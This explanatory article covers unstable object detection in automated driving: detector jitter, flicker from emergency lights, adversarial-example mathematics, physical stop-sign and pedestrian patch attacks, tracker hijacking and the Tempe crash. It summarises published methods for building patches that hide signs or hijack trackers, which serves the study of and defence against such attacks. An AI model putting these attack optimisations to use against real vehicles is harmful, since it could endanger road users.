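In the paper's results for vehicles, the more accurate detectors were mostly the more stable ones, with a correlation coefficient of about 0.83 across all 11 detectors, although the paper reports no evident correlation between accuracy and stability. The exceptions are large enough to matter when choosing a detector. TransFusion was the most accurate on vehicles, yet six less accurate detectors were more stable. Its confidence scores fluctuated, while its boxes were among the steadiest in location, extent and heading. This does not fit well with the explanation the paper suggests, that camera images are an indirect guide to exact positions.

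Pedestrians score lower than vehicles with every detector, partly because they are small. If a detected box jumps 10 centimetres sideways, the IoU falls to 0.90 for a car 2 metres wide, but to 0.71 for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide.

### Parked cars that seem to move

Schröder and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, traced how unstable lidar boxes affect the behaviour of a real vehicle. Their research car runs Autoware with the CenterPoint detector. When the box around a parked car jitters, the tracker computes a false speed for it. If the parked car's predicted path then crosses the research car's path, the planner stops the research car. In one recorded scene, the software predicted that a stationary vehicle would merge into the lane at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour).

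The usual precaution is to treat everything below a certain speed as stationary, but jitter can produce apparent speeds well above any sensible limit. The researchers therefore had the network estimate how uncertain each position was, and tested whether an object had moved further than that uncertainty could explain. Their program splits a short series of detections into two halves and calculates

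z = |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions in the two halves, s₁² and s₂² are the average variances that the network predicts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of independent detections. If z exceeds a limit, the object counts as moving. Otherwise the program sets its speed to zero and averages its position.

Consecutive detections of one object are correlated, so the researchers set n₁ and n₂ to 1, however many detections each half contains. Suppose each half has five detections with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the mean positions of the two halves differ by 30 centimetres. Treating the detections as independent gives a z of 2.4, which most statisticians would call significant. With n₁ and n₂ set to 1, z is 1.1, and the car counts as parked. A car moving at 3 metres per second would shift by 1.5 metres between halves centred half a second apart,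 which gives a z of 5.3 even with n₁ and n₂ set to 1.

On nuScenes, a public dataset, the method did no better than a simple speed threshold. On the researchers' own test drives, it substantially reduced false predictions of movement and unnecessary stops. They attribute the difference to how the data are distributed. Objects in nuScenes fall into two clear groups, moving and stationary, but their own recordings contained a third group, with high apparent speeds and low values of z, that accounted for most of the false speeds. They had adapted the detector to their vehicle with only 1,357 labelled lidar scans, and they think such a mismatch between training data and use makes jitter worse. A detector that looks steady on a public benchmark may therefore jitter much more on a new vehicle.

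The test drives had no reference labels, so the evidence from the road is weaker than a measured error rate would be. A longer series of detections gives a more reliable result, but the program then takes longer to detect that a parked car has started moving.

### Flashing emergency lights

Flashing lights cause flicker with a measurable rhythm. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems to film cars with emergency lights. Two were Level 2 systems, one from a Tesla Model 3 and the other from a manufacturer the paper doesn't name. The other five were Level 1 devices sold under the brands HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The researchers ran four publicly available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the footage. The experiment therefore tested the commercial cameras, but not the manufacturers' own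 vehicle-detection software.

In the Tesla footage, the detectors scored the car above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights were on, three detectors' scores repeatedly fell below 0.4, and SSD's score went from 0.98 in one unlit frame to 0.03 in a lit one. Flare from the lights spreads across the lens and changes the colours of the whole car in the image. The best evidence that the lights cause the changes in score is that, with a blue light, all four detectors' scores fluctuated about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured.

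The effect varied with the light and the surroundings. The researchers tested 14 flashing patterns. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN rarely lost the car, but with red and blue lights, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. In one series of recordings, the same detector's lowest score dropped from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. None of the three added trackers made up for the lost detections, probably because the misses were far from independent. At 1.3 flashes a second and 24 frames a second, one cycle lasts about 18 frames, so a low score can persist for several frames.

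Existing programs for removing flare from photographs didn't solve the problem. The average score stayed below 0.6 with all of them, and most took at least 40 milliseconds per image, while a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. The researchers' remedy, Caracetamol, processes each frame in two ways. A network removes the flare, and a copy of the detector retrained on images with artificial emergency lights processes the result. The original detector also processes the untouched frame, so that no existing detection is lost. Caracetamol then merges the two sets of detections.

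On videos of real emergency vehicles from YouTube, the combination of flare removal and retraining had very different effects on three detectors:

| Detector | Average score, before and after | Range of scores, before and after | Share of scores above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.23 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 71% → 95% |
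| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 47% → 56% |

SSD's scores rose slightly but didn't become steadier. YOLOv3's improvement depends on the threshold, because the share of its scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. None of the measures counts false detections, so the results don't show whether the retrained detectors report more cars that aren't there.

The study began with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. On the project's website, which calls the effect EpileptiCar, Feldman, Shams and colleagues write that they "do not know" whether it could have caused those crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors or the crash footage, and they did not examine the other sensors that Teslas use, such as radar. They note in their paper that investigations had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The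 US road safety regulator NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights, but did not say why.

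## How adversarial inputs work, and whether flicker is the same weakness

A flashing light lowers a detector's score by accident, whereas an attacker searches for the change that lowers it most. The mathematics used in training makes this search fairly easy. To train a network, software calculates how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can use the same calculation to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, then leave the weights alone and adjust the image to increase it.

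### The search for an adversarial input

Let x be an image and y its correct class. The loss J(x, y) measures the network's error and is high when the network gives class y a low probability. An attacker who would be satisfied with any wrong answer looks for a change δ that solves

maximise J(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

The limit e keeps the change small. To get a particular wrong answer t, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, the attacker instead minimises J(x + δ, t).

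Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem approximately in one step:

δ = e · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each pixel value. It is positive where a higher value would raise the loss and negative where a lower value would. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every pixel value moves by the full e in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and e = 0.25, the method raised one network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. In one photograph, changing pixel values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store altered the network's answer.

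One step would be enough if the loss rose at a constant rate. In practice the gradient changes along the way, so attackers usually take many smaller steps and recalculate it each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + a · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Here a is the step size. If a pixel value moves more than e from the original, or out of the valid range, the clip function sets it to the nearest allowed value. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran 100 such steps, each towards a chosen wrong class, against a standard network that classified 94.1% of small photographs correctly. With e at 3/255, the network's accuracy fell to 3.7%.

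A detector has many outputs, so the attacker has to choose which to change. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) used a hiding attack on YOLO that pushed every output towards zero, so that the detector reported nothing. They admitted that this wasted effort on box coordinates, which don't matter if the detector reports no box.

### Aligned and random changes

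A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that every weight has size m, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker changes every input by e in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds e·m to the score, and the total change is

aligned change = e·m·n

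If the signs of the changes are random instead, each input adds either +e·m or −e·m, and most of these contributions cancel. The average effect is zero. The variances add up to n·(e·m)², so the typical size of the effect is the square root of that:

random change = e·m·√n

The aligned change moves the score √n times as far as random changes of the same size, which is 1,000 times as far for a million inputs. With e = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the attacker moves the score by 10, while random changes move it by about 0.01. If the weights vary in size, the ratio is somewhat lower, about 800 for normally distributed weights.

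Goodfellow and colleagues derived the aligned formula and concluded that enough inputs alone make a model vulnerable. The formulas explain why an attack can succeed with a change that people can't see, while sensor noise of the same strength usually does nothing. They also explain a control experiment in the same paper, where training on images with random noise barely helped against the one-step attack because very little of that noise points in the harmful direction. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

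But many of the disturbances behind flicker aren't random in this sense. A longer exposure, for example, brightens all the pixels together. If 51% of the weights are positive and 49% negative, brightening a million inputs by e moves the score by 0.02·e·m·n, which is 20 times the effect of random noise and a fiftieth of the attacker's. In a linear model, the effect of a natural change can fall anywhere between that of random noise and that of an attack, depending on how closely the change happens to align with the weights.

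Deep networks are only partly linear. Many divide the space of possible inputs into a huge number of regions. Within each region the output is a linear function of the input, but the effective weights differ between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation's basic assumption. The arithmetic still shows how a million tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a deep network's score will move.

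### One weakness or several?

Ford and colleagues' formula linking errors in random noise to adversarial errors assumes a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, but they also gave a limit that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because the median distance to an error then equals this limit. With noise of strength σ = 0.1, for example, the median distance can reach 0.5 only if the network errs on fewer than about three in ten million noisy copies.

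This is a theorem, so nobody can train a network to escape it. However, it applies to images that already contain noise and does not cover fog, exposure or movement. Ford and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial inputs, made a network more accurate on noisy and blurred images. But on images with severely altered contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. Results for fog were similar. The researchers also found an exception for noise, where a network for handwritten digits had become more resistant to small adversarial changes but no better at handling noise.

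Shankar and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they compared differently trained classifiers on groups of similar video frames. The "share lost" below is the drop in accuracy from the central frames to the worst neighbouring frames, divided by the accuracy on the central frames.

| Training | ImageNet-Vid, central → worst | Share lost | YouTube-BB, central → worst | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
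| Standard | 67.5% → 52.5% | 22% | 57.0% → 43.8% | 23% |
| With a corruption such as noise or blur | 68.8% → 53.2% | 23% | 62.3% → 45.7% | 27% |
| Adversarial | 54.3% → 40.8% | 25% | 53.6% → 43.2% | 19% |
| CLIP | 95.3% → 89.2% | 6% | 95.2% → 88.5% | 7% |

In percentage points, the adversarially trained network lost slightly less accuracy than the standard one on both sets of videos. (The paper prints its first drop as 12.4 points, but the accuracies differ by 13.5.) It also started less accurate, and as a share of starting accuracy, its loss was larger than the standard network's on one set and smaller on the other. Each accuracy has a margin of error of two to three points, so the benefit may be close to zero. Adversarial training helps far more under attack. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% with e at 8/255. If flicker were the same weakness,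 one would expect to see more of that gain on video.

Training with noise or blur didn't steady the results either. CLIP, which had learned from more than 400 million web images, was by far the steadiest network. Its training data differ from the other networks' in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference matters, but it does show that a network can flicker much less without adversarial training.

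*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered a rival explanation, attributing the weakness to faint patterns in the training data that do help to tell the classes apart. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and non-robust if it is useful but an attacker's small changes can make that average negative. For example, if a faint texture has an average of 0.3 and an attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the texture indicates the wrong class. A shape with an average of 0.8 would still be at 0.3 after the same shift. Ordinary training rewards the use of both features because it includes no preference for those that people can see.

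The main experiment trained a network on images whose labels would almost all look wrong to a person. The researchers might faintly alter a photograph of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They altered a whole training set this way, choosing the wrong classes at random, and trained a new network on it. The new network did well on unaltered photographs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten classes, accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the label was always the next class in a fixed list, so a network that relied on visible shapes would have been wrong nearly every time. The network trained on those labels still reached 33.4%.

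The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are also useful for recognising real cats. This would explain why an alteration computed for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar faint patterns, and an attacker who can't see inside a car's network depends on that similarity. However, according to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of these patterns look meaningless in isolation but are tied to the shapes and textures that people recognise, so it may be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

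Ilyas and colleagues conceded that adversarial inputs could have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues have since measured how often they do. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. An alteration that exploits patterns in the data should also affect the copies, while one that exploits an accident of one network's training, which they call a bug, should barely affect them. Among successful attacks with e at 3/255, 39.6% barely affected the copies. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%, so stronger attacks relied almost entirely on patterns in the data.

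The two kinds of adversarial input also responded differently to further changes to the image. The researchers flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the adversarial images and changed their colours at random. Ordinary adversarial inputs kept their wrong class in 95.1% of cases, while 85.7% of those designed to leave the copies unaffected went back to the correct class.

A moving camera also shifts and crops the image. Errors caused by a network's bugs would then tend to come and go between frames, as flicker does, while an attack on patterns in the data could last for many frames. This is an inference from results on small still images, and the attacked network was trained with similar random changes, so it would need testing on video. If it is right, adversarial training might make a network's output on video only slightly steadier, because much of what the network learns from it concerns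 errors tied to patterns in the data.

Calling flicker and adversarial vulnerability the same weakness is therefore too strong. The image changes a camera produces differ from those an attacker computes, and resistance to one has carried over only partly to the other. A good result under attack doesn't guarantee steady detections, so engineers who want them have to measure steadiness on video.

### From pixels to stop signs

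The attacks described so far changed the pixels directly, which somebody at the roadside can't do. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this limit would protect cars. They altered photographs of stop signs, changing each pixel value by up to a fifth of its range, then printed them and photographed the prints. Of the pictures made with the iterated method that had fooled YOLO digitally, 32% no longer fooled it when photographed from half a metre, and 86% no longer did from a metre and a half. These figures are rough, because YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs from the longer distance.

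They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. Since the distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches, they expected a simple majority vote over recent frames to correct such errors.

In one of their own results, however, the patterns failed less often from further away. When they attacked a sign classifier with the one-step method, 70% of the patterns failed from half a metre but only 22% from a metre and a half. They attributed this to the patterns being coarser and so easier to make out from a distance. A linear model shows why coarseness helps. If a pattern alternates between brighter and darker at every pixel, moving it by one pixel reverses every pixel, and it pushes the score in the wrong direction.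 If the stripes are ten pixels wide, the same movement reverses only a tenth of the pixels, and the pattern keeps 80% of its effect.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a general method for producing patterns that survive. They put the changes of view into the optimisation problem itself:

maximise the average over views v of log P(t | v(x′)) − λ·d(v(x′), v(x))

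Here x′ is the altered object, v(x′) is the picture of it from one random view, and P is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class t. The function d measures the visible difference from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, software draws a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each, and uses the average to update x′. Alterations that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from another largely cancel out in the average.

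The researchers printed a plastic turtle with such a pattern and took 100 photographs from many viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of them, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in two. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso was classified as an espresso in 59 photographs, as another wrong object in 31, and as a baseball in 10. These results answered the question Lu and colleagues had raised about whether such patterns could exist, but for a network that classifies a whole picture, not for a detector. The wider the range of views a pattern has to work from, the larger the change to the object's appearance generally has to be.

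Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the idea to real stop signs. Their stickers minimise

λ·‖M·δ‖ + N + the average over photographs i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

M is a mask that confines the change δ to chosen areas of the sign. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph i. Some of the photographs were real, taken at various distances and angles, because simulated views can miss physical effects. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

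When the researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, their classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 positions in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled while driving past at up to 20 mph. Without stickers, it read the sign correctly every time. The margins were sometimes narrow. From five feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the classifier scored the speed limit at 0.39 and the stop sign at 0.30. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more randomly, the share of images read as the speed limit fell to about 70%, although the classifier still failed to recognise the stop sign in about 90%.

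*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from Lu's group, focused on that cropping. The same stickers didn't fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A detector has to find the sign itself and can't place its box very accurately, so the pattern reaches the network at an uncertain size and position. The paper limited its claim to the evidence of the time. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, produced patterns that fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large.

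*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method and made a later version of YOLO miss a stop sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. It also described an appearing attack, in which inconspicuous stickers made the detector report stop signs that weren't there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with patterns that people would probably notice, but people would still recognise the stop sign.

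The original objection was right about attacks designed for a single view but wrong as a general prediction. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection. An attacker needs much less expertise to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating stickers as a special danger, but it is weaker when the sign stays readable to people. A covered sign is likely to attract attention and be repaired, while a sticker that looks like graffiti may stay up for months. All the stop-sign results above come from tests of components rather than whole vehicles, so they don't show whether a car would run the sign.

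Later work has tried to make the patterns less conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the patch along the edge of a traffic sign and leaves the number or arrow in the middle untouched. One network traces the sign's outline, and another generates an edge patch that matches the background in colour, texture and fine detail. The attack succeeded in up to 90% of cases, including against networks it hadn't been designed for. Printed versions worked from several distances and angles. However, the paper treated sign recognition as classification, as Eykholt's group had done in 2017, so the 90% figure doesn't account for a detector having to find the sign first.

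## Whether tracking absorbs perception errors or prolongs them

A tracker can bridge a gap in the detections of a real object, or it can keep tracking a false detection. The outcome depends on how it predicts and matches boxes, and on two numbers that determine when a track begins and ends.

### Prediction and matching

For one coordinate of a box, a Kalman filter predicts the next frame by adding the velocity v (in pixels per frame) to the position p:

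p′ = p + v

If the tracker then matches a detection at position z to the track, the filter corrects both values by a fraction of the difference:

p = p′ + K(z − p′)

v = v + G(z − p′)

The fractions K and G depend on how much noise engineers expect in the detections and how uncertain the prediction is. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) describes the result as a weighted average in which the more certain value counts for more. Suppose a car's box is at pixel 400 and moves 4 pixels per frame, so the prediction is 404, but the detector's box jitters to 410. With K = 0.5, the track moves to 407, so half of the error enters the track. With K = 0.1, it moves only to 404.6, but the filter would also be slow to follow a car that actually swerved.

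If no detection matches, the filter keeps its prediction. The track continues at its last known velocity, to 408, 412 and so on, and the planner still receives it as a car.

A tracker usually matches detections to existing tracks by overlap, and it rejects a match if the detection's IoU with the predicted box is too low. A stray box far from every prediction therefore can't move an existing track, though it may start a new one.

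A tracker creates a track only after H consecutive frames with a detection, and deletes it after R consecutive frames without one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the first rule filters out occasional false detections and the second bridges occasional misses. The values of H and R vary a good deal. Wang and colleagues took H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 from an older version of Autoware. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R (6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second).

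### How long a track lasts

Suppose that H = 4, R = 6, and an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, each independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all of six given frames is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. A car travelling at 30 mph with 20 frames a second covers 4 metres in six frames.

That sounds like good protection, but an approaching car goes through many overlapping groups of six frames. If each frame is a miss with probability p, the average wait for n misses in a row is

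(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)·pⁿ) frames

With p = 0.6 and n = 6, this gives 51 frames, or 34 metres. Once the tracker has deleted the track, it needs four detections in a row to create a new one, a rule meant to keep out false objects. The same formula, with 0.4 for the chance of a detection, gives an average wait of 63 frames, or about 43 metres, before the tracker creates a new track for the real sign.

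The deletion rule, by contrast, protects only an object that already has a track. A patched sign comes into view without one. If the patch works from far away, the tracker may never create a track, and then it makes no difference whether R is 6 or 40.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested this with known attacks. They used five pairings of attack and detector, drawn from four detectors and three methods of making stop-sign patches: RP₂ (the detector version of the sticker method from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from a normal driving position at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine stretches of road.

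The researchers then used these rates in a driving simulator, where the car had a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and a standard control program. In every frame, the simulator randomly deleted the correct detection of the sign with the probability measured for that distance. The researchers tested each pairing ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the car never ran the sign.

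They then redesigned three of the five attacks and repeated the test.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original patch | Violations, original patch | Frames missed, redesigned patch | Violations, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |
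| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% | not redesigned | |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | not redesigned | |

The original figure of 71.2% is only about five percentage points higher than the rate for an unaltered sign, which YOLOv2 missed in 66.4% of frames, averaged over the same nine stretches. YOLOv2 didn't detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and between 10 and 15 metres it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one. The result for Faster R-CNN is also weak evidence about tracking, because the attack failed in 95% of frames and so left the tracker almost no errors to absorb. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the network differed from the one the patch was made for.

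The other pairings are more informative. YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB patch in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph had to brake, so the sign always had a track by then.

### What the redesign changed

The first change was to train the new patches on each sign size in proportion to how often it occurs on a real approach. Earlier attacks gave every size in pixels equal weight. A sign's size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The sign therefore takes twice as long to grow from 30 to 60 pixels as from 60 to 120, but equal weighting gives the second range twice as many training images as the first, when it should get half as many.

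The second change is to optimise the patches only for the distances at which errors matter, from where the detector would first find a clean sign down to the braking distance. Wang and colleagues showed in simulation with RP₂ that a narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. A patch optimised for signs of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 68.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. One optimised for 30 to 416 pixels never hid it there, though it worked very well at 4 to 5 metres, where a car at that speed could no longer stop.

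Neither change was enough alone. Across the six combinations of attack and speed in the table, the first change alone raised the violation rate by an average of 20 percentage points and the second alone by 28, while both together raised it by about 70. FTE on YOLOv5 caused no violations at 25 mph without an extra penalty that favours smooth patterns, because the redesigned patch hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

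The table leaves out speeds at which the car ran the sign even without an attack. This excludes three of the nine possible combinations, two of them with YOLOv2, which detects signs too late for faster driving.

The original violation rates of zero are uncertain, since ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. They also depend on hard braking. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings at 35 mph, the original FTE patch caused no violations if the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. With gentler braking at 3.4, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the older Autoware settings. The redesigned patch caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs in every setting, including R = 40, as one would expect if it prevents a track from forming at all.

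Wang and colleagues also tested a patterned T-shirt from earlier research that hides its wearer from detectors. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesign, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The comparison had no plain shirt as a control, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused. Still, the results mean the claim that "existing attacks have no effect on the vehicle" holds for the stop-sign patches tested but not for physical attacks in general.

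All these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the detector's internals. Wang and colleagues also caution that they did not test any commercial driving system or any attack on a complete vehicle on the road. A system that remembered signs for longer than a few frames might behave quite differently.

### Random misses and clustered misses

Deleting detections at random ignores that real misses tend to come in runs. The nine stretches capture the effect of distance, but the simulator treated every frame within a stretch as independent. Each stretch except the nearest covers 5 metres, or about seven frames at 30 mph.

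A small road test shows that a detector can miss a person for many frames in a row. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a patch printed on an A4 sheet while a car approached at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet, a small version of YOLO detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision. At 20 frames a second, that is at least 40 consecutive misses, enough to delete a track even with R = 40. However, the test didn't include a tracker, and few cars drive towards people at walking pace using only a camera.

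Return to the sign that the detector misses in 60% of frames. If frames are independent, a gap lasts 2.5 frames on average. Suppose instead that a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, so that the average gap lasts ten frames, or half a second. The chance of missing the sign in six given frames is then

0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 35%

instead of 4.7%, although the detector still misses the sign in 60% of frames.

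But clustering also groups detections together, which helps the tracker create a new track. The chance of four detections in four given frames rises from 2.6% to about 25%. Which effect is larger depends on the miss rate. The table gives the share of time an object would spend without a track over a long drive, with H = 4 and R = 6. In the clustered case, both the gaps and the runs of detections are four times as long on average as in the independent case.

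| Frames missed | Without a track, independent misses | Without a track, clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |

Clustering makes a weak attack far more effective, has little effect on a moderate one, and gives the tracker some chance against a strong one.

The simulation therefore probably made the original patches look weaker than they are, at least those that hid the sign only in some frames near the braking point, and it may have made the redesigned ones look a little too strong. The redesigned FTE patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. If frames were independent, the chance that any given four would all contain detections, and so create a track, would be about two in 100,000. If detections came in runs of four on average, it would be 2.8%. Settling the question would require feeding the tracker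 the recorded hits and misses in their original order, rather than their averages.

### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do more, in fewer frames, by giving the tracker a false box to follow than by hiding an object. They call this tracker hijacking. In the first attacked frame, a patch on the back of a car makes the detector stop reporting the car's real box and report another of similar shape, shifted slightly to one side. The shift is as large as it can be while the tracker still matches the false box to the car's existing track. The filter treats the shift as movement and gives the track a sideways velocity.

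An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why a few frames are enough. A car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the image, K is 0.5, G is 0.2, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3.

1. The false box appears 50 pixels to the left. Its IoU with the prediction is 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The track moves 25 pixels to the left and gains a velocity of 10 pixels per frame.
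2. In the next two frames the patch only has to hide the car. The track coasts to 35 and then 45 pixels.
3. The attack stops and the detector finds the car again in its true place. The prediction is now 55 pixels away, the IoU is 45/155, or 0.29, and the tracker rejects the match.

From here on, the tracker's rules prolong the error. The hijacked track drifts sideways until R frames have passed without a match, and the real car has no track until H frames have passed, even though the detector now identifies it correctly. With the recommended settings, three bad frames (a tenth of a second) produce a false moving car for two seconds and leave the real car without a track for a fifth of a second.

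If the attacker had stopped after the first frame, the prediction would have been only 35 pixels off, and the real car would have recovered its track. Jia and colleagues found much the same in their experiments, where one attacked frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on a filter setting, and two to three were enough on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack that only hid the car succeeded at most about 25% of the time until it lasted R frames.

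They describe two uses for a patch. On a parked car, it could make the car seem to pull out in front of an approaching vehicle, which then brakes hard. On the car ahead, it could make that car seem to leave the lane. The first looks more dangerous, since two seconds give a planner plenty of time to react to a false obstacle, while a vehicle at 30 mph travels only 2.7 metres during a gap of a fifth of a second.

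Their evidence is limited, though. They digitally altered 20 recorded video clips, which they had selected from 100 as suitable, and counted an attack as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any track. They did not test how a vehicle would respond. *ControlLoc* (2024) judged the original attack to have limited effectiveness even on digital video, and presented a printed patch that was four times as effective. It also tested complete driving software in a simulator, where the vehicle collided or made an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of cases on average.

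Li and Velipasalar built a program that compares a detector's output on each frame with its output on a slightly simplified copy, since adversarial inputs often stop working when the image changes. They reasoned that only attacks lasting longer than R frames could affect the tracker, so the program should raise an alarm only when the discrepancy lasts that long. This avoids many false alarms, but a hijacking attack would be over well before the alarm.

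### The Tempe crash

Tracking can also fail because the software keeps too little of an object's history. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's data that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian.

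| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
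| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The program that predicted paths normally used an object's earlier positions, but it did not use them after the object's classification changed. Each time the woman was reclassified, the program therefore treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to build a history, the program combined that history with the typical goal of the class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane rather than cross it.

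The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the braking only gradually. Within those limits, stopping from about 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. By then the sensors had followed her for 3.5 seconds. A program that had kept her positions would probably have shown, in time to stop, that an object was moving steadily towards the car's lane, even if it could not identify the object.

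In this case the assigned class flickered while the detection persisted, so a stability measure that only records whether a detection is present would have missed the flicker.

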